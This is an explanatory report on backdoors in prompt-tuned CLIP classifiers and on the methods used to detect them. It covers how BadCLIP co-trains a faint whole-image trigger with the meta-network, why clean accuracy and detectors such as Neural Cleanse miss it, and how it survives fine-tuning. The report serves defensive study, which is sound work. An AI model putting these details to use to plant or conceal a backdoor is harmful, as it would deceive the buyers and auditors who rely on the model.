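# Detecting backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP models: methods and limits

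## CLIP, prompt tuning and the question a detector must answer

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that an attacker adds during training. The classifier assigns images containing a secret pattern to a class the attacker chose, and classifies all other images normally. Backdoor detection means trying to find this behaviour without knowing the pattern. The classifiers in this report are versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with written descriptions, adapted by prompt tuning. Prompt tuning trains a very small set of new parameters and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged.

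Suppose a wildlife agency has a few hundred labelled camera-trap photographs but nobody on staff who can train a model. It sends the photographs to a company that sells training as a service and receives a file of weights. The resulting model classifies the agency's test photographs well, and the agency must decide whether to deploy it. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the provider in this arrangement as semi-honest, meaning that it follows the agreed training procedure and delivers a working classifier, but also plants a backdoor. The paper introduces a detector that searches for the backdoor's trigger, a faint pattern across the whole image. Anyone who knows the pattern could slip an image past a monitoring system or an automated entrance gate.

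### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. The cosine similarity between two vectors measures how closely an image and a sentence agree. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, they adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones.

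A classifier comes almost free with such a model. One writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a fox", and passes it through the text encoder to get a class vector $w_i$. For an image $x$ with image vector $f(x)$ and $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f(x),w_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(f(x),w_j)/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. The smaller it is, the more a slight lead in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues let training set the temperature, starting from 0.07, with a limit that keeps it from falling below 0.01. An invented example with three classes shows how much depends on it:

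| Class | Cosine similarity | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.28 | 50.8% | 95.2% |
| Fox | 0.25 | 33.1% | 4.7% |
| Wolf | 0.20 | 16.2% | 0.03% |

At the lower temperature, a similarity lead of 0.03 is enough for near certainty. This sensitivity also helps an attacker. Raising the wolf similarity from 0.20 to 0.30, with the other two unchanged, increases the probability of wolf from 0.03% to 87.6%.

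That lift can come from the image vector moving towards the wolf description or from the description's vector moving towards the image. In an ordinary image classifier, the class vectors are fixed after training, so only the image vector can move. The same is true of CLIP with hand-written prompts, but when the prompt depends on the image, the description's vector can move too.

### From written prompts to computed ones

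Hand-written prompts are fussy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, report that inserting the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on Caltech101, a standard set of object photographs. Their remedy, CoOp (Context Optimization), gives up on words. It replaces the context "a photo of a" with $M$ vectors of the same size as CLIP's word vectors, 512 numbers each, and learns them from labelled images:

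$$t_i=\{v_1,v_2,\ldots,v_M,c_i\}$$

Here $c_i$ is the word vector (or vectors) of the class name. All classes usually share the same context. Training runs each prompt through the text encoder, compares the resulting class vectors with the image vector, and backpropagates the error through the encoder to update only the context vectors. With 16 labelled images per class, this method beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets.

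The learned context turned out to fit the training classes too closely. The same four researchers, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, trained CoOp on half the classes of each dataset and tested it on both halves. It averaged 82.69% on the classes it had trained on and 63.22% on the others, where plain CLIP with written prompts reached 74.22%. They proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), which adjusts the context afresh for every image:

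$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(f(x)),\qquad m=1,\ldots,M$$

The meta-network $h_\theta$ has two small layers that reduce the image vector to a sixteenth of its size and then expand it again. CoCoOp adds the output, a single vector, to every context position. The prompt for class $i$ becomes $t_i(x)=\{v_1(x),\ldots,v_M(x),c_i\}$, and the class vector in the probability formula becomes $g(t_i(x))$, where $g$ is the text encoder. Accuracy rose to 71.69% on the new classes and fell by about two points on the old ones.

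CoCoOp trains the context vectors and the meta-network together and nothing else. The count below is for the version with four context vectors.

| Part of the model | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | frozen | frozen |
| Text encoder and class-name vectors | frozen | frozen |
| Context vectors | trained, 2,048 numbers | trained, 2,048 numbers |
| Meta-network | absent | trained, 32,768 numbers |

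That makes 34,816 trained parameters, compared with roughly 150 million in CLIP itself, or about one for every 4,300. Jindal and colleagues call the meta-network the only trained component, though their experimental setup also lists four learnable context vectors. On either account, both encoders stay frozen. This matters for detection because OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so an auditor can compare the delivered encoders with the originals number by number. A perfect match shows that the encoders are unchanged, but the auditor can't check the 34,816 new parameters this way because no reference copy of them exists.

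The meta-network is small but has a large influence, because its output vector enters the prompt of every class and the text encoder combines it with each class name differently. A change in the image can therefore rearrange all the class vectors while barely changing the image vector.

### Backdoors, and why test accuracy misses them

A backdoor's trigger is the secret pattern that activates it, such as a coloured patch, faint noise over the whole image or a slight warp. The target class is the class that the backdoor makes the model assign to triggered images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that it classifies correctly.

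A buyer can measure clean accuracy but can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger. The buyer can infer almost nothing about one from the other, because they describe the model's behaviour on different images. An attacker who controls training can optimise both at once by rewarding correct answers on ordinary images and the target class on triggered ones. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) did this with a backdoor in the prompt generator. Averaged over 11 datasets, its backdoored models had 79.55% accuracy on ordinary images of the training classes, against 80.47% for clean CoCoOp models, and classified 99.52% of triggered images as the target class.

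The gap is wider in places. On pet breeds not seen in training, the backdoored model scored 84.03% and the clean one 97.69%. But on new aircraft types the backdoored model scored higher, at 31.83% against 23.71%. A buyer could learn little from either model's score, because they have no clean version to compare theirs with and low accuracy has many causes besides a backdoor.

In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) found the same pattern when several parties train a prompt together and a quarter of them are malicious. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoors that worked. On aircraft photographs, it was 32.3% without the attack and 32.8% with it, while the model assigned 93.9% of triggered images to the target class. The attack was much less effective on some other data (16.3% for pets), so backdoors planted through shared training do not always work.

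### Data, images, participants, models

Defenders have looked for backdoors at several points in a model's life, and the methods answer different questions.

Screening the training data looks for triggered or mislabelled examples before training begins. In the outsourcing case, the agency sends clean data and the provider adds the trigger on its own machines, so the agency never holds the poisoned set.

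Other methods screen individual images once the model is in use. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) compares each incoming image with two sets of texts. One set, written by GPT-4, describes the classes in detail, and the other pairs each class name with an irrelevant sentence. An ordinary image matches the real descriptions noticeably better. For a triggered image the gap is smaller, presumably because its vector reflects the trigger more than the content of the picture. The method flags any image whose gap falls below a threshold. In tests on ImageNet, a large general-purpose image collection, with three target classes, it rated a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 95 to 98 times in 100. Most of the experiments concern backdoors in CLIP's encoders. For the one prompt-tuned backdoor they tried, Niu and colleagues had to modify the texts, and the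 result was about 98 in 100, slightly below that of an older method that overlays images on one another. BDetCLIP needs no access to the weights and screened 50,000 images in about three minutes. However, an agency that has to accept or refuse a file needs a check that works before deployment.

SABRE-FL addresses federated prompt learning, in which many participants tune a shared prompt on their own data and a central server merges the results. Khan and colleagues train a small classifier to tell image vectors of clean pictures from those of triggered pictures, using triggers they make themselves on Caltech101. In each round the server drops the participants with the most suspicious vectors. On the aircraft data this cut the attack's success rate from 93.9% to 7.6%. The method requires image vectors from the participants and an upper bound on how many participants are malicious. If an agency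 has only one provider, dropping that provider leaves no other participants.

Khan and colleagues plot clean and triggered image vectors and find them clearly apart. Jindal and colleagues plot them for a prompt-tuned backdoor and find that they largely overlap, with a separation appearing only in the meta-network's output. Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional vectors are weak evidence for resolving this disagreement. The disagreement hardly matters for the agency, because it has no triggered images to plot.

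Model-level detection examines the delivered file as a whole and classifies it as backdoored or clean. The agency needs this verdict before anyone relies on the file.

### What the defender has and lacks

Jindal and colleagues assume the defender is an independent security firm that audits the file for the buyer. The firm has the model's architecture and weights, so it can compute how any output changes with any pixel. It also has a list of classes that might be the target, and about 1,000 unlabelled out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which belong to none of those classes. It doesn't know the trigger or the target class, and it has no triggered images.

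The unrelated images are a modest requirement, since anyone can download them and the buyer need not share private data with another company. They suffice if the backdoor works on any image, as Jindal and colleagues expect of prompt-tuned backdoors. They may not be enough to detect a trigger that works only on certain images, such as photographs of deer.

A search that goes through a class list one class at a time can find the backdoor's target only if the target is on the list. In their experiments, Jindal and colleagues used up to 50 candidate classes per dataset and made sure that the true target was among them. A buyer with 1,000 classes would have to scan them all or risk leaving out the target.

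### Trigger inversion

With weights, classes and images in hand, the defender can try to work backwards from the model to the trigger. This is trigger inversion. For each candidate class $c$, one searches for a single image change $\delta$ that sends all the available images to $c$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} L(x+\delta,\,c)\qquad\text{subject to a limit on }\delta$$

$D$ is the pool of images, and $L$ is a penalty that shrinks as the model's output moves towards class $c$. The search adjusts only the image change and leaves the model's weights fixed. It starts from a pattern, often random noise, and adds it to a batch of images. It then computes how to change each pixel of the pattern to reduce the penalty, takes a step in that direction, and cuts back whatever exceeds the limit. In a CoCoOp model, the calculation runs through the image encoder, the meta-network and the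 text encoder, so the search can exploit a backdoor that works by moving the class vectors. After enough steps, the defender tests the finished pattern on images not used in the search, then repeats the process for the next class.

Without a limit, the search could reach any class in any model, for example by covering the image with a picture of a wolf to reach the class "wolf". The defender hopes that, within the limit, a planted backdoor makes one class much easier to reach than the others. A detector gives each class an anomaly score, which measures how far it stands out from the model's other classes, and flags the model when the largest score passes a threshold.

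That hope can fail in two ways. Clean models also have image changes that push most inputs into one class, which Jindal and colleagues name as a known cause of false alarms in earlier inversion methods. Setting the limit also requires a guess about the trigger. A search that may alter only a few pixels will have trouble reproducing faint noise spread over the whole image, while one restricted to faint changes cannot reproduce a bright patch.

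### Scoring the detectors

A detector might give four backdoored models anomaly scores of 4.1, 3.0, 2.6 and 1.8, and two clean models scores of 2.2 and 1.1. With a threshold of 2.5, it would flag three of the four backdoored models and neither clean one. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch the fourth backdoored model but also wrongly flag a clean one.

Precision is the share of flagged models that really are backdoored, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

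$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ counts correct flags, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. At a threshold of 2.5, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. At 1.5, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Of the eight possible pairs in the example, seven are in the right order (the exception is 1.8 against 2.2), so the AUROC is 0.875. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the models in the test, but not where an auditor with one new file should set it.

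The mix of models also matters. Jindal and colleagues test four backdoored models for every clean one. On such a set, a useless detector that flags every model would be right 80% of the time and have an F1 of 0.89, but its AUROC would be 0.5. They report AUROC over whole models and use F1 for a stricter task, identifying the target class among the candidates. With 50 candidates and one true target, flagging every candidate would produce 49 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.04. A detector can also succeed at the first task but fail at the second if it flags a backdoored model because of the wrong class.

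## BadCLIP: a backdoor in the prompt generator

Before BadCLIP, attackers planted backdoors in CLIP by changing the model itself, either by poisoning its original training data or by fine-tuning an encoder on many extra images. Bai and colleagues presented BadCLIP at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2024. They trained only the prompt generator and left both encoders unchanged.

This means the attack needs little data. Bai and colleagues compared it with BadEncoder, an earlier attack that fine-tunes the image encoder, on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. BadEncoder caused the model to assign 99.96% of triggered images to the target class when it had 50,000 extra images, but only 17.39% when it had 1,000. BadCLIP reached 98.57% using only the 16 labelled images per class that both methods received. A provider could therefore plant the backdoor using only the few hundred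 photographs that the wildlife agency sends for training.

### Another attack with the same name

A second attack at the same conference is also called BadCLIP. In *BadCLIP: Dual-Embedding Guided Backdoor Attack on Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tune CLIP on image-text pairs after poisoning a small fraction of them. A poisoned pair might combine a caption about bananas with a photograph of something else that contains the trigger. The fine-tuning changes the encoders, so any classifier later built on them inherits the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also poisons contrastive training. Below, BadCLIP always means the prompt-tuning attack by Bai and colleagues.

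Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced both 2024 attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and replaced parts of each attacked model with clean ones. Liang's attack succeeded 99.93% of the time with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but only 9.94% of the time with a clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder, which is about the rate expected by chance. Bai's attack succeeded every time when both the backdoored prompt component and the trigger were present, and about 10% of the time with only one of them.

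However, they also report 100% success for Bai's attack when a new classifier uses only the image features, which is hard to explain if the image encoder is unchanged. Their version of the attack may differ from the original, so the audit is only supporting evidence about where the backdoor is.

### From a faint pattern to a wrong label

A backdoor whose target class is "wolf" is meant to make the model classify a photograph of a deer as a wolf when the photograph contains the trigger. The trigger is a noise pattern the size of the image, and the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. It changes no pixel by more than 4 out of 255 brightness levels. Bai and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 40.49 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.4 levels, and they could see no difference between the clean and triggered pictures. Raising the limit from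 1 level to 4 made almost no difference to the success rate, so the attack didn't need changes this large.

The image encoder turns the triggered photograph into a vector that differs slightly from the clean one and still resembles the vectors of other deer. With hand-written prompts, that would usually be the end of the matter. In a CoCoOp model, the vector also goes into the meta-network. Between its two layers, Zhou and colleagues placed a step that sets negative values to zero. Leaving out constant offsets, its output for an image vector $z$ is

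$$h_\theta(z)=W_2\,\max(0,\,W_1z)$$

A network of this form can behave normally on ordinary images and still turn the small change made by a faint trigger into a large one. As an invented example, suppose one of the middle values is −0.02 for an ordinary image. The step sets it to zero, so it contributes nothing to the output. If the trigger raises the value by 0.05, it becomes 0.03 and passes through. A weight of 50 in the second layer then turns it into 1.5, a large change in the context. A real backdoored network may spread the effect over many such values.

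The changed context moves all the class vectors, and training has arranged this movement so that "wolf" wins. The wolf vector can move towards the image vector, the deer and fox vectors can move away from it, or both can happen. The similarity that decides the outcome is

$$s_{\text{wolf}}(x+\delta)=\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\;g(t_{\text{wolf}}(x+\delta))\big)$$

The trigger $\delta$ appears twice in this expression, through the image vector and through the prompt. It therefore reaches the text encoder even though the user supplies only an image and nobody tampers with any text.

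Bai and colleagues separated the trigger's effects on the two encoders by computing the similarity between the image and the target prompt in four ways. They gave the image encoder either the clean or the triggered image, and independently generated the text encoder's target prompt from either image. The average similarity was highest when both inputs came from the triggered image. The attack therefore works through both encoders, and a defender who uses the clean image for either one will underestimate the attack's effect.

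### Training the trigger along with the model

The attacker trains the meta-network to classify ordinary images correctly and assign triggered ones to the target class, while adjusting the trigger within the limit on brightness changes. Many older backdoors instead start from a fixed pattern, such as a small white square, and teach the model to recognise it. Because BadCLIP adjusts the trigger during training, the attacker finds a pattern that the frozen image encoder already responds to in a usable way, which helps explain why such a faint trigger is enough.

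### How well the attack works

Bai and colleagues tested the attack on 11 datasets, including everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, textures, satellite images and human actions. They also tested it on classes, datasets and image styles absent from training, because a provider may not have data that exactly match the client's task. In these transfer tests, they kept the target class from the training set.

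| Test images | Clean accuracy, CoCoOp | Clean accuracy, BadCLIP | ASR, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes seen in training, 11 datasets | 80.47% | 79.55% | 99.52% |
| Unseen classes, same 11 datasets | 71.69% | 69.86% | 99.02% |
| Ten other datasets, after training on ImageNet | 65.74% | 65.31% | 99.98% |
| Four altered versions of ImageNet, after training on ImageNet | 59.91% | 59.35% | 99.92% |

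The success rate hardly varies. Its lowest value in the first two rows is 96.93%, for unseen texture classes. On nine of the ten other datasets it is 100%, even though some, such as the food and human-action sets, have little in common with ImageNet's categories.

Clean accuracy varies more. The backdoored model scored 49.77% on unseen texture classes, compared with 56.00% for clean CoCoOp, and 53.40% on unseen satellite classes, compared with 60.04%. It did slightly better than clean CoCoOp on unseen flower classes. The average gap on seen classes is less than one percentage point, so an attacker who trains for a client's own classes can mostly avoid these losses.

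The attack also works with very little data. With one labelled image per class, the combined success rate on seen and unseen classes was 98.01% for car models, 94.77% for human actions and 88.25% for everyday objects. With four images per class, the rate was above 98% on all three. The attack also worked on a different kind of image encoder and on two versions of OpenCLIP, which is trained separately from CLIP.

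Jindal and colleagues later repeated the attack on ten of the 11 datasets while preparing their detection experiment. Their backdoored models classified 99.04% of triggered images from seen classes as the target class, and 96.70% of those from unseen classes. The lowest rates were 90.16% for unseen textures and 91.72% for unseen aircraft. On clean images from seen classes, the backdoored models averaged 81.73% accuracy, compared with 82.19% for the clean models. These results support the original paper's main finding, although the attack transferred somewhat less well to new classes than that paper reported.

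A buyer can't count on removing the backdoor by training the model a little more. On Caltech101, ordinary fine-tuning only lowered the attack's success rate on seen classes from 99.7% to 98.9%. CleanCLIP, a form of fine-tuning designed to weaken backdoors, lowered it to 89.2%. Bai and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes the parts of a network most sensitive to changes in the input. By the time pruning had removed the backdoor, the model had lost much of its clean accuracy.

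### Why the prompt has to depend on the image

Bai and colleagues also built a version of the attack without a meta-network. Its context vectors are the same for every image, as in CoOp, so the trigger can only act through the image vector. The averages over the 11 datasets are as follows.

| Prompt | ASR, seen classes | ASR, unseen classes | Clean accuracy, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
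| Same for every image | 95.31% | 2.21% | 76.19% | 62.73% |
| Computed from the image | 99.52% | 99.02% | 79.55% | 69.86% |

A fixed prompt is enough for a backdoor on the training classes, so a client who orders a CoOp model for a closed list of species is still exposed. But the backdoor almost disappears on unseen classes, where its 2.21% success rate is about what random guessing would achieve with 45 classes.

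The likely reason is that training can arrange the vectors of the classes it uses so that triggered images are closest to the target's vector. A new class name produces a vector that was not adjusted during training, and a triggered image may well be closer to that vector than to the target's. When the prompt depends on the image, the trigger in each image also changes the vectors of the target and its competing classes, including classes not seen in training.

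Two other differences between the models could have contributed. Fixed prompts transfer poorly in general, but this can't explain most of the result, because clean accuracy falls by about 13 points between seen and unseen classes while the success rate falls by 93. The fixed-prompt attack also has far fewer trainable parameters. The comparison can't rule out this explanation, because it removes the meta-network's extra capacity together with its dependence on the image. Separating the two effects would require a fixed-prompt attack with a similar number of trainable parameters.

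### What happens to the vectors

To check whether the trigger worked mainly through the image vector, Bai and colleagues plotted the image vectors of clean and triggered pictures from ten random ImageNet classes. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. If the trigger did work mainly through the image vector, the triggered pictures should all cluster near the target class, as usually happens in backdoored classifiers that use images alone. Instead, they still formed separate groups by true class. The image encoder had evidently kept the content of each picture, so much of the shift towards the target class had to come from the text side. Bai and colleagues call this an indirect indication, which is fair for a plot of ten classes.

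Jindal and colleagues plotted image vectors and meta-network outputs for images from outside the model's classes. The image vectors largely overlap, but the meta-network's outputs for the triggered images form a single tight cluster, so the meta-network produces nearly the same context for every triggered image, whatever it shows. Jindal and colleagues also compared a backdoored model with a clean one. A slight change to the image moved the target's text vector substantially in the backdoored model and hardly at all in the clean one. Without the clean model, the large movement could have been explained as a normal property of CoCoOp.

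Khan and colleagues describe the attack differently, as a drift that leaves the triggered image's vector closer to the target class's text vector than to the true class's. That is true of every successful attack on CLIP, whichever vectors have moved, so it isn't evidence for one account over the other.

The meta-network's only input is the image vector, so if its outputs for clean and triggered pictures differ, the image vectors must differ too. The image vectors overlap in the plots because the change the trigger makes is small compared with the ordinary differences between pictures, and a two-dimensional plot is likely to lose it. A classifier trained to detect the change could still find it, which may be how Khan and colleagues separated clean from triggered image vectors in their federated setting.

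### What a detector can infer

BadCLIP leaves the encoders unchanged, so any test of the encoders alone will give the same result for a backdoored model as for a clean one. Evidence of the backdoor has to come from the context vectors and the meta-network, or from the behaviour of the complete classifier.

The trigger is faint and covers the whole image, so a detector that expects a small patch is poorly suited to finding it. Bai and colleagues ran one such detector, Neural Cleanse, and BadCLIP passed its test much as a clean model did. A search that allows every pixel to change by up to 4 levels includes the BadCLIP trigger among its candidates, but may still not find it.

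A backdoor that works on almost any picture is useful to an attacker who can't predict what the camera will record, but it also lets an auditor search for the backdoor with unrelated pictures. The transfer results support this for BadCLIP. However, an attacker could make the backdoor less general by choosing a visible trigger, or by training the model to respond to the exact pattern but not to close copies.

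## Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor: searching for a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known method for finding a backdoor in a complete classifier, predates backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP. For each class, it searches for the smallest trigger that makes the classifier assign images to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller trigger than the rest. According to *UNICORN* (2023), most later trigger-inversion methods build on this one and look for a fixed pattern of pixels. Pixel Backdoor, introduced in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), uses the same idea with a different search method. Both teams designed their detectors for ordinary image classifiers, where a typical trigger was a white square in the corner of the image.

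### A mask and a pattern for each class

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the image there:

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i,j$ is the pixel's position and $c$ is its colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the image and 200 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.1 gives 110.

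For each candidate class $y_t$, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

$X$ is a set of clean images and $f$ is the model under test. The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model becomes more confident that the altered images belong to class $y_t$. The second term penalizes the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. A 4 × 4 square with mask values of 1 has an L1 norm of 16, and so does a region of 40 pixels with mask values of 0.4.

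The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Raising it makes the mask smaller but the candidate class harder to reach. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in the candidate class. The search therefore finds a working trigger for almost every class, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor, and the classes differ only in how large that trigger has to be.

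For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

### Deciding when a mask is suspiciously small

With one mask size $s_i$ per class, Neural Cleanse looks for a class far below the rest. It measures distance from the median, in units based on the median absolute deviation (MAD):

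$$\mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname*{median}_i\,|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|,\qquad \text{index}_i=\frac{|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because one extreme class barely changes them. The method flags a class if its index is larger than 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask. A class with an unusually large mask also gets a high index, but that only means it is hard to push inputs into that class.

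Here are two invented models with a backdoor whose target class is "wolf".

| Class | Mask size, model A | Index, model A | Mask size, model B | Index, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (target) | 20 | 5.4 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Fox | 80 | 1.3 | 45 | 0.7 |
| Deer | 95 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.4 |
| Bear | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hare | 105 | 0.3 | 130 | 0.4 |
| Lynx | 110 | 0.7 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Badger | 120 | 1.3 | 180 | 1.1 |

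The median is 100 in both models. In model A, the sorted distances from it are 0, 5, 5, 10, 20, 20 and 80, so the MAD is 10 and the denominator is 14.8. Wolf is 80 below the median, which gives an index of 5.4, and the test flags the model. In model B, the MAD is 50 and the denominator is 74.1, so the same wolf mask has an index of only 1.1. The test misses the backdoor, even though wolf still needs the smallest mask.

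A mask can't be smaller than zero, so a small mask's anomaly index can't exceed the median divided by (1.4826 × MAD). Once the MAD exceeds about 34% of the median, the test can't flag any class, however small its mask.

Having more classes also creates more chances for false alarms. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of non-target classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or about one class in a clean 50-class model. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution. The test flagged no classes in the clean face model, which has 1,283 classes, but it flagged 23 non-target classes along with the target in the backdoored version.

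### Results on ordinary classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Four had a white-square trigger covering about 1% of the image, and the other two had a trigger covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, and all the matching clean models stayed below 2.

The recovered triggers were often smaller than the planted ones. In one face model, the attacker's white square covered 576 pixels, and the search found a mask of 171 in the same place. In one of the models with a 7% trigger, the original covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found a mask of 311 in a different part of the image. Patterns the attacker never used can evidently activate a backdoor, which helps detection because the search only has to find any small pattern that produces the target label.

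Large triggers were harder to detect. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, the target class no longer stood out from the others once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 39% for the model that recognizes 1,283 faces, but only 18% for the digit model, where even classes without a backdoor were easier to reach.

### Pixel Backdoor: changing pixels without a mask

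Tao and colleagues argue that the mask makes the search needlessly hard. Because the formula multiplies the mask by the pattern, the best value of each depends on the other, and the search can get stuck on a trigger that is larger than necessary. To show this, they searched for a change that would make a clean CIFAR-10 model classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many of them only slightly, and succeeded on 66% of the images. Their own search altered 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%.

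Pixel Backdoor drops the mask and gives each colour value in the image two adjustable numbers. One, $p$, controls how much to brighten it, and the other, $n$, how much to darken it:

$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+255\,q(p)-255\,q(n)\big),\qquad q(u)=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(u)+1\big)$$

The function $q$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and clipping keeps the result within the valid brightness range. With two curves, "no change" lies on the flat tail of both, so the search can leave a pixel unchanged. A search would be unlikely to settle there with a single curve from full darkening to full brightening, because "no change" would be at the curve's steepest point.

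The penalty on the mask gives way to an approximate count of changed pixels:

$$\alpha\sum_{i,j}\Big[\max_c\,q\big(p_{i,j,c}/10\big)+\max_c\,q\big(n_{i,j,c}/10\big)\Big]$$

Because the penalty uses the maximum over the three colour channels, changing all three channels of a pixel adds no more to it than changing one. The search adjusts the weight $\alpha$ according to how many images the model currently assigns to the target class.

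The penalty depends much more on whether a pixel changes than on how much it changes. Setting $p$ to −2.07 brightens a pixel by 4 levels and gives a penalty of 0.40. Setting it to 2.07 brightens the pixel by 251 levels and gives a penalty of 0.60. The second change is more than 60 times as large, but its penalty is only 1.5 times as high, so minimizing the penalty favors changing a few pixels a lot.

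After searching every class, Pixel Backdoor applies the same outlier test to pixel counts instead of mask sizes. If the numbers in the table above were pixel counts, it would also catch model A and miss model B. A better search helps only if it lowers the target class's count relative to the others or narrows the spread of the other classes' counts.

Pixel Backdoor did better than Neural Cleanse on ordinary classifiers. Tao and colleagues tested both methods on four public models with a WaNet backdoor, which an attacker triggers by slightly warping the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four backdoors, while Pixel Backdoor gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15 and detected them all.

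### What a faint change does to the assumption

Both methods rest on an inequality that Wang and colleagues state for a backdoor with target class $t$ and trigger $T$:

$$\delta_t\le|T|\ll\min_{i\neq t}\delta_i$$

$\delta_i$ is the size of the smallest change that sends all images to class $i$. The left part holds for any backdoor that works on every image, because the planted trigger is one such change. The right part is an assumption, which holds if the attacker used a trigger much smaller than any change that would move images into an innocent class.

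BadCLIP's trigger breaks this assumption if size means the number of changed pixels, because it may alter all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The inequality then implies only that the target class's smallest trigger fits inside the image, which is true of every class. The same trigger is tiny if size means the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4 levels out of 255.

Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by summing its mask values, so faint changes add less to the total than they would to a count of changed pixels. Moving a mid-grey pixel 4 levels towards black or white takes a mask value of about 0.03. Over the whole image, those values add up to roughly 1,570, about the same as a solid square of 40 × 40 pixels. But the mask can't copy the BadCLIP trigger exactly, because BadCLIP adds the same amount to dark and light pixels, whereas blending towards white changes dark pixels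 more.

Jindal and colleagues predict that searches of this kind will push a few pixels to extreme values and never find a faint trigger. This prediction fits Pixel Backdoor well but Neural Cleanse less so, since Tao and colleagues criticise Neural Cleanse for altering too many pixels too slightly.

The search can still succeed when a trigger covers the whole image, as Pixel Backdoor did with the WaNet warp. Tao and colleagues concluded from the recovered triggers that the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small trigger can supply. So $|T|$ can be large while $\delta_t$ stays small. Experiments are needed to tell whether a BadCLIP model has a similar weakness.

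### Neural Cleanse on a BadCLIP model

Bai and colleagues concluded that BadCLIP resists Neural Cleanse because a clean and a backdoored Caltech101 model both had very small index values.

Bai and colleagues state the test's threshold backwards. They write that Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when a class has an index *below* 2, but Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index is *above* 2. Under the reversed rule, very small values would mean that the method had detected the backdoor and had also raised a false alarm on the clean model. Their conclusion makes sense only under the original rule, so the error is most likely in the wording and not in the experiment. The result is still a single comparison on one dataset, and it doesn't explain why the target class failed to stand out.

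### What the searches found on Caltech101

Jindal and colleagues ran both methods on a clean Caltech101 model and on four models backdoored with BadCLIP, WaNet, Blended, and SIBA. Their supplement gives the success rate and size of the trigger recovered for the target class. Blended adds clearly visible random noise to the whole image. SIBA changes only 1,600 pixels, about 3% of the image, by at most 8 levels each.

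| Model | Success, Neural Cleanse | Mask size | Success, Pixel Backdoor | Size measure, Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.64% | 9,875 | 85.77% | 64,122 |
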